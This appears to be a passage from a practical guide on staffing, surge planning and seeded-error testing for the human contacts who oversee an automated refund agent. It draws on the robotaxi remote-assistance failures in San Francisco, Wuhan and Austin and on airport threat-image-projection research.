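Delays can then create more cases. A customer who has waited an hour may write again, perhaps through another channel, and the marketplace counts the second message as a new case.

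Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, worked out staffing for requests that arrive in batches. They modelled a support centre for driverless cars in which a car that predicts trouble sends out many simulated versions of the situation ahead, and assistants answer them all at the same time. The number of assistants has to grow in proportion to the size of the batch, even if the centre is quiet most of the time. For example, if 20 refund cases arrive at once, six have to wait even if all fourteen contacts were idle.

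Robotaxi companies have already had such failures on public roads. On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go cars stopped in the streets of Wuhan, which the police attributed to a "system failure" (The Express Tribune, 2026). The failure began at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global (2026). One passenger sat in a car on a ring road for nearly two hours while trucks drove past on both sides. According to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*, the passenger's video showed repeated calls to the number on the car's screen being cut off. Another passenger needed half an hour to reach customer service (ForkLog, 2026). It isn't known whether too many people were calling or the help line had also failed. Either can happen in a common failure, which can disable the contacts' own tools just when the cases arrive.

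### The San Francisco blackout

The best-documented overload of remote assistants began on Saturday 20 December 2025, when a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and traffic lights went dark across the city.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published days later, gives the company's explanation. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes send a remote assistant a request to confirm that they have interpreted the situation correctly. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it had few cars on the road, and they had worked during smaller outages. That Saturday, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals and sent so many requests at about the same time that a backlog built up. Some answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended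 the service, directed its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

The city's account is more serious. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) counts 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. One car can stop several times, so this is not the number of cars, although some reports give it as that. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. According to the county's transport authority, SFCTA, at least three cars obstructed emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. More than 60 cars had to wait for someone to come and move them.

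Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. Waymo's explanation partly supports him. The cars could mostly handle dark signals, but a rule that made sense for a small fleet produced more questions than the assistants could answer. However, the rule was part of the cars' design, and Waymo's main remedy was a software update that gives cars information about power cuts so that they send fewer questions. The lesson for an organisation running an agent is to recalculate the load from every escalation rule whenever the number of runs grows, for the worst day as well as the average one.

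Having too few assistants may have been only part of the problem. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, speculates that companies may lack good systems for sorting, queueing and reassigning requests when they exceed capacity, and that this can make delays spiral. Robotaxis were also blocking one another. An assistant who handles each car's request separately may free a car that still can't move, because the request from the car in front of it is further back in the queue. A milder version of this happens with refunds, when one contact cannot close a case until a colleague has dealt with another payment on the same order.

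At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives told city supervisors that the company analyses demand closely and can add assistants to meet it. They could not say how many people it had added for emergencies, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Supervisor Myrna Melgar called the support infrastructure adequate for "the day-to-day" but not for disasters. Staffing based on past demand has this weakness because past data may not include a comparable emergency.

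Since 1 July 2026, California has required robotaxi companies to keep a telephone line for emergency services, answered within 30 seconds by someone who knows the vehicle's situation. Guaranteeing a fast answer to every call costs much more than keeping the average wait short. On an ordinary day, the marketplace's 14 contacts would answer 85% of cases within 30 seconds, and reaching 99% would take 19. A separate line for urgent cases, with its own staff, is cheaper than answering every case that fast.

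### Why Waymo's ratio cannot be copied

Waymo is one of the few companies to have published staffing figures for people who support autonomous systems. In a letter to Senator Markey, it reported about 70 remote assistants on duty at any given time in February 2026 and a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one assistant for every 43 cars. People work in shifts, so Waymo's total workforce of assistants must be several times larger than the 70 that KQED reported.

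Planning with that ratio would be a mistake, because the number of contacts needed depends on how often the system asks for help and how long each answer takes. If each of the marketplace's runs lasts a minute, about 167 are in progress at any time, and one contact for every 43 runs would mean four contacts. They would finish only 16 of the 40 cases that arrive each hour. Waymo says in its letter that a typical interaction lasts seconds, but it withholds the number of requests.

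*Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) reports an older estimate, by the researcher Goodall, of how many remote operators would be needed if all American cars drove themselves. Goodall assumed one request per 397 hours of driving and five minutes per request, and arrived at 19,072 operators working in shifts. At that rate, 3,000 cars in constant use would make fewer than eight requests an hour and keep less than one assistant busy on average. Waymo had 70 on duty. Some of them were spare capacity, and some of their tasks are simple, such as checking whether a car is clean, but the gap is far too wide for a planner to guess the request rate.

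All seven companies refused to tell Senator Edward J. Markey how often their assistants help, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Several called this a trade secret. Waymo also argued that the raw number of requests is not material, because its cars resolve the vast majority of them before an assistant answers. That is a fair point about ordinary days, when such requests take the assistants little time. During the blackout, though, the raw number mattered because far more cars than usual were waiting for an answer. An organisation that buys an agent should ask the supplier how many cases the agent escalates per thousand runs, and how many of those still need a person by the time someone reaches them.

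Waymo's numbers also reflect a single point in time. Its letter describes a service in six cities, and by August the company was deploying cars to 15, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). Waymo expects the number of requests per mile to keep falling as the cars improve. Falling rates reduce the work on ordinary days, but a larger fleet produces a larger surge of requests when something affects all the cars in a city.

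### Responses to overload

The marketplace could avoid any backlog in the bad hour by having 30 contacts on duty, since 120 cases at 15 minutes each add up to 30 hours of work. On ordinary days, two-thirds of those contacts would have nothing to do. It costs less to prepare responses that begin when the surge does. The following table assumes that a manager notices the surge after 30 minutes, when 32 cases are waiting, and chooses one response. For grouping, it also assumes that 80 of the 120 cases share one cause and take two minutes each once a contact knows the cause.

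| Response | Most cases waiting | Queue clear, counted from the start of the surge | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 5 h | Missed deadlines |
| Six reserve contacts join | 52 | 2 h 18 min | Six trained people who can drop other work |
| Halve the agent's runs | 34 | 1 h 57 min | About 7,200 delayed runs |
| Group the cases with one cause | 32 | 1 h 40 min | Someone has to recognise the cause |
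| Stop the agent | 32 | 1 h 4 min | About 5,700 delayed runs |

Stopping the agent clears the queue fastest, and it delays fewer runs than halving their number would, because the stop is much shorter. The table makes stopping look slightly better than it is, since customers will keep complaining about refunds from before the stop. The 5,700 delayed runs will also produce about 23 escalations, so the marketplace should release them gradually. If nobody has corrected the cause before the agent restarts, the surge will resume.

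A written threshold makes the decision easier for a contact who is reluctant to stop a profitable system. Fourteen contacts finish 56 cases an hour, so once 19 cases are waiting, the next case will wait about 20 minutes. In the example, the queue reaches that length 18 minutes after the surge begins. The marketplace could have software halt the affected type of run at that point and ask a manager whether to resume.

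Zoox similarly monitors how busy its assistants are and, if necessary, offers fewer cars to customers, calls in more assistants or moves sessions to another centre. The California DMV can now force companies to offer fewer cars by limiting fleet size, one of the new powers listed in its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

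Grouping escalated runs is worth trying early because it also finds the error. If software finds that 25 of the last 32 escalated runs used the same discount code, one contact can investigate a single case thoroughly while an engineer looks for the others in the log. But a customer with a damaged lamp may also have used the code, and a bulk correction would close that falsely matched case before anyone reads it. Trying the correction on ten orders first may not reveal such a case, so customers also need an easy way to object.

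Reserves need the same practice as the regular contacts, which rules out most managers. The marketplace can draw on clerks who normally decide refunds without the agent, as long as they attend the briefings on the agent's updates and can open its records.

Tiers let an organisation keep its most experienced people for the hardest cases. Waymo's highest tier is the Event Response Team, which deals with collisions, talks to police and passengers, and arranges towing. But with tiers, one group can be idle while another has a queue. If the marketplace splits its fourteen contacts into two teams of seven, each with half the cases, the average wait rises from 39 seconds to almost two and a half minutes. Senior contacts should therefore take simple cases whenever they have nothing harder to do. A citywide event also creates a lot of work for the top tier, so that tier needs its own reserve.

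During any surge, contacts should stop taking cases in order of arrival. Waymo told the supervisors that it had since created a kind of triage system for this. The natural order for refunds is by the deadline for correcting each error. At 5 p.m., for example, an overpayment due to leave with the 6 p.m. batch comes before a refused claim that the contact can still correct the next day. Among cases with the same deadline, larger losses come first.

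All this is less urgent if nothing gets worse while a case waits. Aurora's trucks are designed to do something safe, such as leaving the freeway, if no assistant responds. Stopping is not always safe, as passengers on the Wuhan ring road found. Smith distinguishes a car that keeps moving safely or reaches a safe place from one that pauses in a lane where a human driver would not. The marketplace's present default is bad because a disputed payment goes to the bank at 6 p.m. whether or not a contact has looked at it. Software should take escalated payments out of the batch until someone decides. A hold also harms any customer who was owed the money and gets it a day late, so it should apply only to the disputed amount and expire after a set time, with a warning to the manager beforehand.

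### Shifts and breaks

Fourteen contacts on duty means fourteen people at their desks, and the payroll has to be much longer. The robotaxi companies' letters describe several ways to organise the work:

| Company | Shift | Breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 12 hours, by day or night, alternating three and four days a week | Lunch and further breaks, always away from the workstation |
| May Mobility | Mostly 9:45 a.m. to 6 p.m. | 10 minutes for every 75 worked, plus 30 for lunch |
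| Tesla | Typically 7.5 hours of active work, on at most five days in a row | Two of 15 minutes, plus 30 for lunch |
| Waymo | Nine hours, for example 5 a.m. to 2 p.m., 1 p.m. to 10 p.m. or 9 p.m. to 6 a.m. | Assistants can log out when tired, and software reassigns their tasks |

May Mobility's assistants work for 6 hours and 55 minutes of the 8 hours and 15 minutes they are present, or 84%. With the same breaks, the marketplace would need 17 people on shift to keep 14 at their desks. If it had only 14 on shift, the average wait would more than double, to 86 seconds, when one of them took a break.

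The marketplace's agent runs day and night. If the load stays at 10 throughout, staffing fourteen desks takes 14 × 730 = 10,220 hours a month. A full-time clerk has 140 hours a month after holidays and breaks, and seven of those go to practice and briefings. That leaves 133 hours, so the marketplace has to employ 77 people. Fewer customers will ask for refunds at 4 a.m., so the marketplace should calculate the load separately for each part of the day. However, small teams need proportionally more spare capacity to absorb random variation in requests. At a quarter of the load, Erlang C gives about five contacts, not three and a half, for a similar wait.

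None of the letters offers evidence that one schedule produces fewer errors than another. With Aurora's 12-hour shifts, open cases change hands less often, but contacts may judge less carefully in the last hours of a shift, particularly at night. Waymo's example shifts overlap by an hour, which would give contacts time to hand over open cases, though Waymo doesn't give this as the reason in its letter. May Mobility's fixed breaks have an advantage over breaks on request, because a conscientious person is unlikely to ask for a break while a queue is growing. Contacts tire fastest during a surge, so the surge plan should specify who relieves them after the first two hours.

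The law leaves most of this to the companies. California's new rules limit people who drive heavy vehicles remotely to 11 hours of driving within a 14-hour window, but there is no such limit for remote drivers of lighter vehicles.

### Outsourcing

About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines, through vendor companies that Waymo supervises. It is the only one of the seven companies with assistants abroad. The Event Response Team, which handles the most complex cases, is entirely in the United States.

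Markey's office calls the overseas work an unnecessary risk, citing longer transmission times, foreign data-protection law and the lack of US driving licences. It also cites a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus after an assistant's mistake, but doesn't establish where that assistant was. A signal typically takes 250 milliseconds to or from the Philippines and 150 within the United States. The extra tenth of a second hardly matters in this job, because a person needs several seconds to answer and the car does its own braking, though it would matter for someone steering the car remotely. The objection about licences concerns knowledge of local rules, which also matters in refunds. A contact who has never dealt with the marketplace's customers or their consumer law may accept a wrong refusal because it looks reasonable.

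Outsourcing has advantages for staffing. A team several time zones away can cover the night during its own working day, and a second site can take over if the first loses its connection. Waymo has four sites for this reason, two of them in the Philippines. A vendor can also employ more people than one client needs on an average day and move them to whichever client is busy.

That last advantage depends on the clients needing extra contacts at different times. If they all run agents on the same model, a faulty update will make them all need the same spare contacts in the same hour. The marketplace should ask the vendor which other clients share its reserve and what models they use. The contract should state how many extra contacts will be available within 30 minutes, whatever happens to the other clients. The marketplace should also pay for hours on duty, because a vendor paid per closed case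 has no reason to keep the four idle people at their desks who hold the wait under a minute.

The contract has to give outsourced contacts the same authority, records and practice as the marketplace's own contacts. If they are only allowed to read a script and forward the case, the cases queue for the people who can act. The marketplace then has to calculate those people's load separately, with its own handling time and deadline.

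## Testing whether contacts correct errors

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, was picking up children with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped for it, as state law requires, and sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

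### What investigators know about the Austin case

The sequence comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Investigators established from video that the stop arms were still out when the car moved off, in daylight and clear weather. The assistant worked in Novi, Michigan. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the assistant answered, and there were no crashes.

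The account does not explain why the assistant answered wrongly. It doesn't describe what the assistant could see, how the company had trained them, how many requests they had handled that morning or how long they looked. The remedy depends on these details. If the camera view hid the stop arms, Waymo should change the display, but if the assistant was rushing through a queue, Waymo needs more people. The prompt's wording may also have contributed because it combined two questions, so an assistant who saw a bus without active signals and one who saw no school bus would both answer "No". Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

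Waymo's cars had already passed school buses because of a software fault. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes cars that stopped for a bus and then set off again too early. In January, by contrast, the car waited until a person gave it wrong information. Waymo says its cars can reject an assistant's advice, so any explanation of the January incident must also cover why the software accepted the answer.

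The bus had cameras that filmed vehicles passing its stop arms. Few refund customers have similar evidence when a retailer's contact makes a mistake, so the retailer has to look for such mistakes deliberately.

### Measures of correction

Response times and customer ratings don't show whether a contact corrected an error. A contact who dismisses the coffee grinder alarm in ten seconds has an excellent response time, and a customer who received €160 for an €80 grinder has no reason to complain. In the letters from Interiano and other company representatives to Senator Markey, Motional lists completed requests and the time they took among its measures of performance. Waymo lists correctness as well as handling time, which is better, but none of the companies reports how often its assistants are wrong.

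Four rates follow an agent's error from the moment it happens to its correction. The results here are invented:

| Measure | Share of | Result | Left of 100 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors that reach a contact | All the agent's errors | 80% | 80 |
| Errors recognised | Errors that reached a contact | 70% | 56 |
| Correct remedies chosen | Errors recognised | 90% | 50 |
| Remedies applied in time | Correct remedies chosen | 80% | 40 |

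The correction rate is the product of the four rates, 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.403, or about 40%. About 60 of every 100 errors stay uncorrected, even though no single rate is below 70%. Even perfect contacts could correct only 80, because the other 20 never reach them. Raising recognition from 70% to 90% would increase the correction rate to 52%, whereas choosing the right remedy every time would increase it only to 45%.

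The share of errors that reach a contact is the hardest to measure, because nobody has a list of unnoticed errors. Suppose a clerk checks 400 of the retailer's 20,000 weekly refund runs at random and finds no errors. The true error rate could still be about 0.75%, or 150 errors a week. It takes less work to feed known errors to the checking program and count how many it escalates.

A fifth measure is the share of correct actions that contacts reverse. Without it, a contact who reverses everything would get a perfect score for recognition. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* covers the same problem at airports. There, the hit rate is the share of dangerous bags that a screener stops, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless bags that the screener stops.

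Suppose 100 escalated cases contain 20 errors. Anna corrects 18 of them but also reverses 24 of the 80 correct actions. Ben corrects 14 and wrongly reverses 8. Their hit rates are 90% and 70%, and their false alarm rates 30% and 10%. Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics for decisions of this kind, separates two causes:

- sensitivity, d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate), measures how well someone tells errors from correct actions;
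- criterion, c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)], measures how much evidence they want before stepping in.

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. Anna and Ben both have a sensitivity of 1.28 + 0.52 = 1.8, so they are equally good at spotting errors. Anna's criterion is −0.38 and Ben's is +0.38, which means Ben hesitates more. More training in refunds would not remove this difference. The retailer has to tell both of them how bad a missed error is compared with a needless reversal.

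### False threat images at airports

Many airports test their screeners with seeded errors, using a method called threat image projection. The software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a real passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. If the screener presses the alarm button, the software reveals that the threat was false, and the screener examines the bag again without the added image.

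In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million false threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners whose hit rate on the false threats was one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of finding the real item. But screeners found 79% of the real items, a lower share than for the false threats. Seeded errors can therefore identify weaker performers while overstating how well people detect real errors.

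Judging one person takes many tests. With about 100 images per screener, reliability reached 0.7, meaning 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners and the rest from chance. Buser and colleagues consider this enough for a first indication, but recommend at least 0.8 before a result has consequences such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 0.8 took 214 images on average. European rules already require screeners below a minimum hit rate to retrain and pass a test before they resume work.

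The test also became less informative. The number of images needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 in the first half-year to 189 in the last, because most screeners were scoring near the top. The data can't show whether they had improved or had learned to recognise the stored images. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easiest images once the average hit rate approaches 90%.

Some false threats are recognizable as fake. In a study by Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, 51 screeners rated 600 of them. After correction for how the researchers had chosen the images, 34% looked artificial or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on a small purse. The share was 65% for images projected onto loose items in a tray but only 8% for those projected onto bags. A seeded refund error can also look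 fake if the supposed customer has no earlier orders or never answers an email.

### Why people miss rare errors

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage task in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. As targets become rarer, searchers look at fewer objects and decide sooner that no target is there, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. The wholesaler's contact, who had seen forty harmless flags in a month, was in a similar position.

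*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before reporting one (a shift in criterion), but their ability to distinguish targets from non-targets (sensitivity) showed no consistent change. Small studies found the largest shifts in criterion, so the average shift may be exaggerated.

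Seeding can counteract this. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a letter T among Ls. When the researchers mixed in extra displays with a known T and gave feedback on them, students found more of the rare Ts in the ordinary displays, without more false alarms. In a later experiment, students searched for either a T or an O. When all the extra displays contained a T, they became better at finding Ts but not Os. A retailer that seeds only double payments may therefore not help its contacts detect wrongly refused claims.

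Becker and colleagues' method included feedback, whereas Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every case was associated with a larger shift towards answering "nothing there". The results probably differ because feedback on every case keeps confirming that targets are rare, while feedback only on seeded cases makes them seem more common. Becker and colleagues' last experiment also suggests that the benefit comes more from making targets seem common than from the feedback itself.

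All these tasks involve looking at an image for a few seconds, whereas a refund contact spends several minutes comparing records and reasoning about them. The contact may also start to expect nothing, but the effect could be much larger or smaller.

### A seeded-error test for refund contacts

The retailer already sets aside an hour a month for each of its 14 clerks to work on simulated errors. At six minutes a case, they can examine 140 cases. Fifty of these could contain an error, ten from each row of the refund table, so that every type is tested. Old logs with the names and amounts changed are the best source. Some of the other 90 should look suspicious but be correct, such as a second payment that a colleague promised by phone. Two experienced clerks who aren't taking the test should agree beforehand on the acceptable remedies for each case and drop any case they disagree about.

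Clerks in a simulation know that errors are coming, so their results show what they can do when alert. To find out what they do during normal work, the retailer also has to place a few seeded errors in the real queue. It should never alter a real customer's refund. It can set up its own accounts with believable order histories, keep their payments out of the 6 p.m. batch, and have a colleague answer emails as the customer, so that the case looks ordinary to the contact.

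Even then, a test can affect real customers. A contact who believes an error is spreading may stop the agent and delay 120 requests an hour, so tests with errors across many orders should run only in the simulation. Someone who knows about the test must be reachable whenever a seeded case is open. The privacy officer must also know, or a fake misdirected email could lead to a real report to the authorities. Software should withdraw seeded cases when real ones are waiting.

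Two live seeded cases a week would make up about 5% of the queue, slightly more than at airports. Each clerk would see about seven a year and need more than 13 years to reach 100. The airport figure of 100 doesn't transfer exactly, because it depends on how much people differ, but live seeding in a team this size can plainly assess only the team as a whole, not individual clerks.

Scoring should follow the measures above. The contact has recognised an error only if they identify it, for example as a double payment, rather than just calling the case "odd". Passing a case to the finance manager counts as the correct remedy when the amount exceeds the contact's limit. A remedy is in time only if it takes effect before the deadline. After each seeded case, the contact should learn what the error was and which record revealed it. Results for correct cases can wait for a monthly summary.

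Clerks can game the test by sharing the answers or learning to recognise the retailer's own accounts, so the retailer needs to replace the test cases and accounts regularly. Clerks can also reverse anything unusual, but the count of wrong reversals will show this. Managers can cheat more easily, by choosing easy errors, so nobody whose department the results could embarrass should select the cases.

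### What 45 out of 50 means

Suppose the clerks find 45 of the 50 simulated errors. The observed rate is 90%, but another 50 errors of the same difficulty might give a different result. The Wilson interval estimates which true rates are compatible with the observed one:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 0.9, n is 50, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. This gives (0.938 ± 0.092)/1.077, or about 79% to 96%. A team that misses one error in five and a team that misses one in twenty-five could both produce this result. Finding 180 of 200 would narrow the interval to 85–93%. For a single clerk who finds four of five, the interval is 38% to 96%, which is too wide to show whether that clerk needs retraining.

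The interval accounts only for chance. If the seeded errors are easier than real ones, as the false threats were at the airport, the true rate could be below 79%. The calculation also assumes that the results are independent. If 14 clerks examine the same four errors, the retailer's 56 results cover only four errors.

### Unannounced drills

An unannounced drill tests the whole route, including whether an alarm reaches the contact. Seeded cases can't test that because they start on the contact's screen. At a randomly chosen time, such as 9:40 p.m. on a Sunday, the test organiser triggers a double payment to one of the retailer's own accounts. The organiser records when the checking program raises the alarm, who answers, whether that person can log in to the payment system, and whether the deputy picks up the phone. Covert tests at airports have the same advantage over projected images, since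 they can also test bag searches and pat-downs.

A drill should include pressing the stop button, because a button that nobody has pressed for a year may no longer work. The retailer can limit the stop to runs on its own test accounts, but it should also occasionally stop all refunds for a minute at a quiet hour to check that the button works on live refunds.

Managers can game drills by holding them when the best clerk is on duty, and colleagues can warn one another. Holding drills at random times and having a single organiser make both harder. If drills are frequent, contacts may also mistake a real alarm for an exercise. Buser and colleagues describe a similar problem at airports, where screeners may assume that a bag is safe once the software indicates that it contains no false threat. Contacts should treat every alarm as real until the organiser tells them otherwise, and a real error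 that turns up during a drill should take priority over the drill.

### Reviews of past decisions

Drills and seeded errors cover only mistakes that someone thought of, but reviews of real decisions can find others. Tesla audits selected remote assistance sessions every week, and experienced assistants also check randomly chosen help requests for correct actions. May Mobility searches its database for sessions that assistants could have handled better and, as described earlier, turns them into simulations.

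A random sample gives an estimate of how often contacts are wrong, but most of its cases will be fine. Searching for poor sessions produces more training material, but it gives no error rate and misses mistakes that left no trace. The Austin answer might have looked like a routine exchange in such a database.

The retailer should review both a random sample of escalations and a sample of those the contact closed as false alarms, where missed errors end up. It could review five of each every week, out of its 40 weekly escalations. It should report the two sets of results separately, because the second sample doesn't represent all decisions. The reviewer should decide each case from the log before seeing what the contact did, because someone who sees the contact's conclusion first is likely to look for reasons to agree with it.

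A team leader who picks the sessions for review can choose flattering ones, and friendly reviewers can be lenient. Contacts may also learn to write persuasive notes. The retailer can check its reviewers by slipping in an old case with a decision known to be wrong. An outside auditor helps against favouritism, but only if the audit covers decisions. In 2025, Waymo commissioned an audit from the certification company TÜV SÜD, which found that Waymo's remote assistance followed an industry standard. Waymo says the auditors examined training and working practices, but mentions no error rate for the answers.

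### Second opinions

A second person can catch what the first one missed, but studies disagree about how much this helps with rare targets. Becker and colleagues cite one experiment in which a second searcher reduced the effect of rarity and another in which a second searcher did not. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to improve the search for rare targets, including having two people work together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, however, found that inserting known cases did not improve detection compared with a second reader.

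The benefit of a second clerk depends on whether the two miss different errors. If each independently misses 30% of errors, both miss only 9%. But suppose 20% of errors are invisible on the page that both clerks see. Each clerk misses those and another 10% through inattention, so together they still miss about 21%. If either clerk can reverse an action alone, and each wrongly reverses 10% of correct actions, together they may wrongly reverse as much as 19%.

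The retailer should save second opinions for large payments and irreversible steps. The second clerk should start from the original records and not see the first clerk's decision. A busy clerk can get around this check by simply agreeing. The retailer can detect this by occasionally sending a test case with a deliberately wrong first opinion attached.

### Retraining, redesign or less autonomy

Managers tend to respond to a missed error by retraining whoever missed it. That is right only if colleagues would have found the error.

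| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| One contact repeatedly misses errors that most colleagues find | Retrain that contact and test them again |
| Most contacts miss the same type of error | Redesign the page or the log |
| Contacts reverse many correct actions | Show the reasons for unusual payments, and explain the cost of each kind of mistake |
| Contacts recognise errors but act too late | Raise their payment limit, hold disputed payments for longer or add staff |
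| Errors do not reach contacts | Change the checking program or the agent's escalation rules |
| Contacts still miss irreversible errors after a redesign | Require approval before the action, or take it away from the agent |

Aurora follows this reasoning in part. When one of its assistants makes a mistake, the company investigates how it happened and may change its software or procedures.

The retailer should set the pass mark before the test. If it needs to be confident that clerks recognise at least 75% of errors, 45 of 50 is enough, since the interval starts at 79%. A result of 40 of 50 (80%) is not enough, because its interval starts at 67%, and the retailer should test more cases before it relies on the team. If the stop control fails in even one drill, the retailer should pause the agent until the control works.

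Reducing the agent's autonomy is the right response when contacts can't realistically correct enough errors. Suppose the agent makes 100 errors a month, contacts correct 40% of them, and the retailer will tolerate at most 25 uncorrected ones. The retailer would have to raise the correction rate to 75%, close to the ceiling of 80% set by the errors that never reach anyone. If 60 of the 100 errors concern orders with discount codes, it can instead give those orders to clerks. The agent then makes 40 errors, and with contacts still correcting 40% of them, 24 stay uncorrected. The clerks will also make mistakes, so the reviews should include their decisions.

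After any change, the retailer should repeat the test with new cases of the same type. Waymo said it had finished updating its cars' software for school buses in November 2025. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that on 9 November 2026 the regulator began to review whether that update had worked, because most of the known incidents had happened after it.
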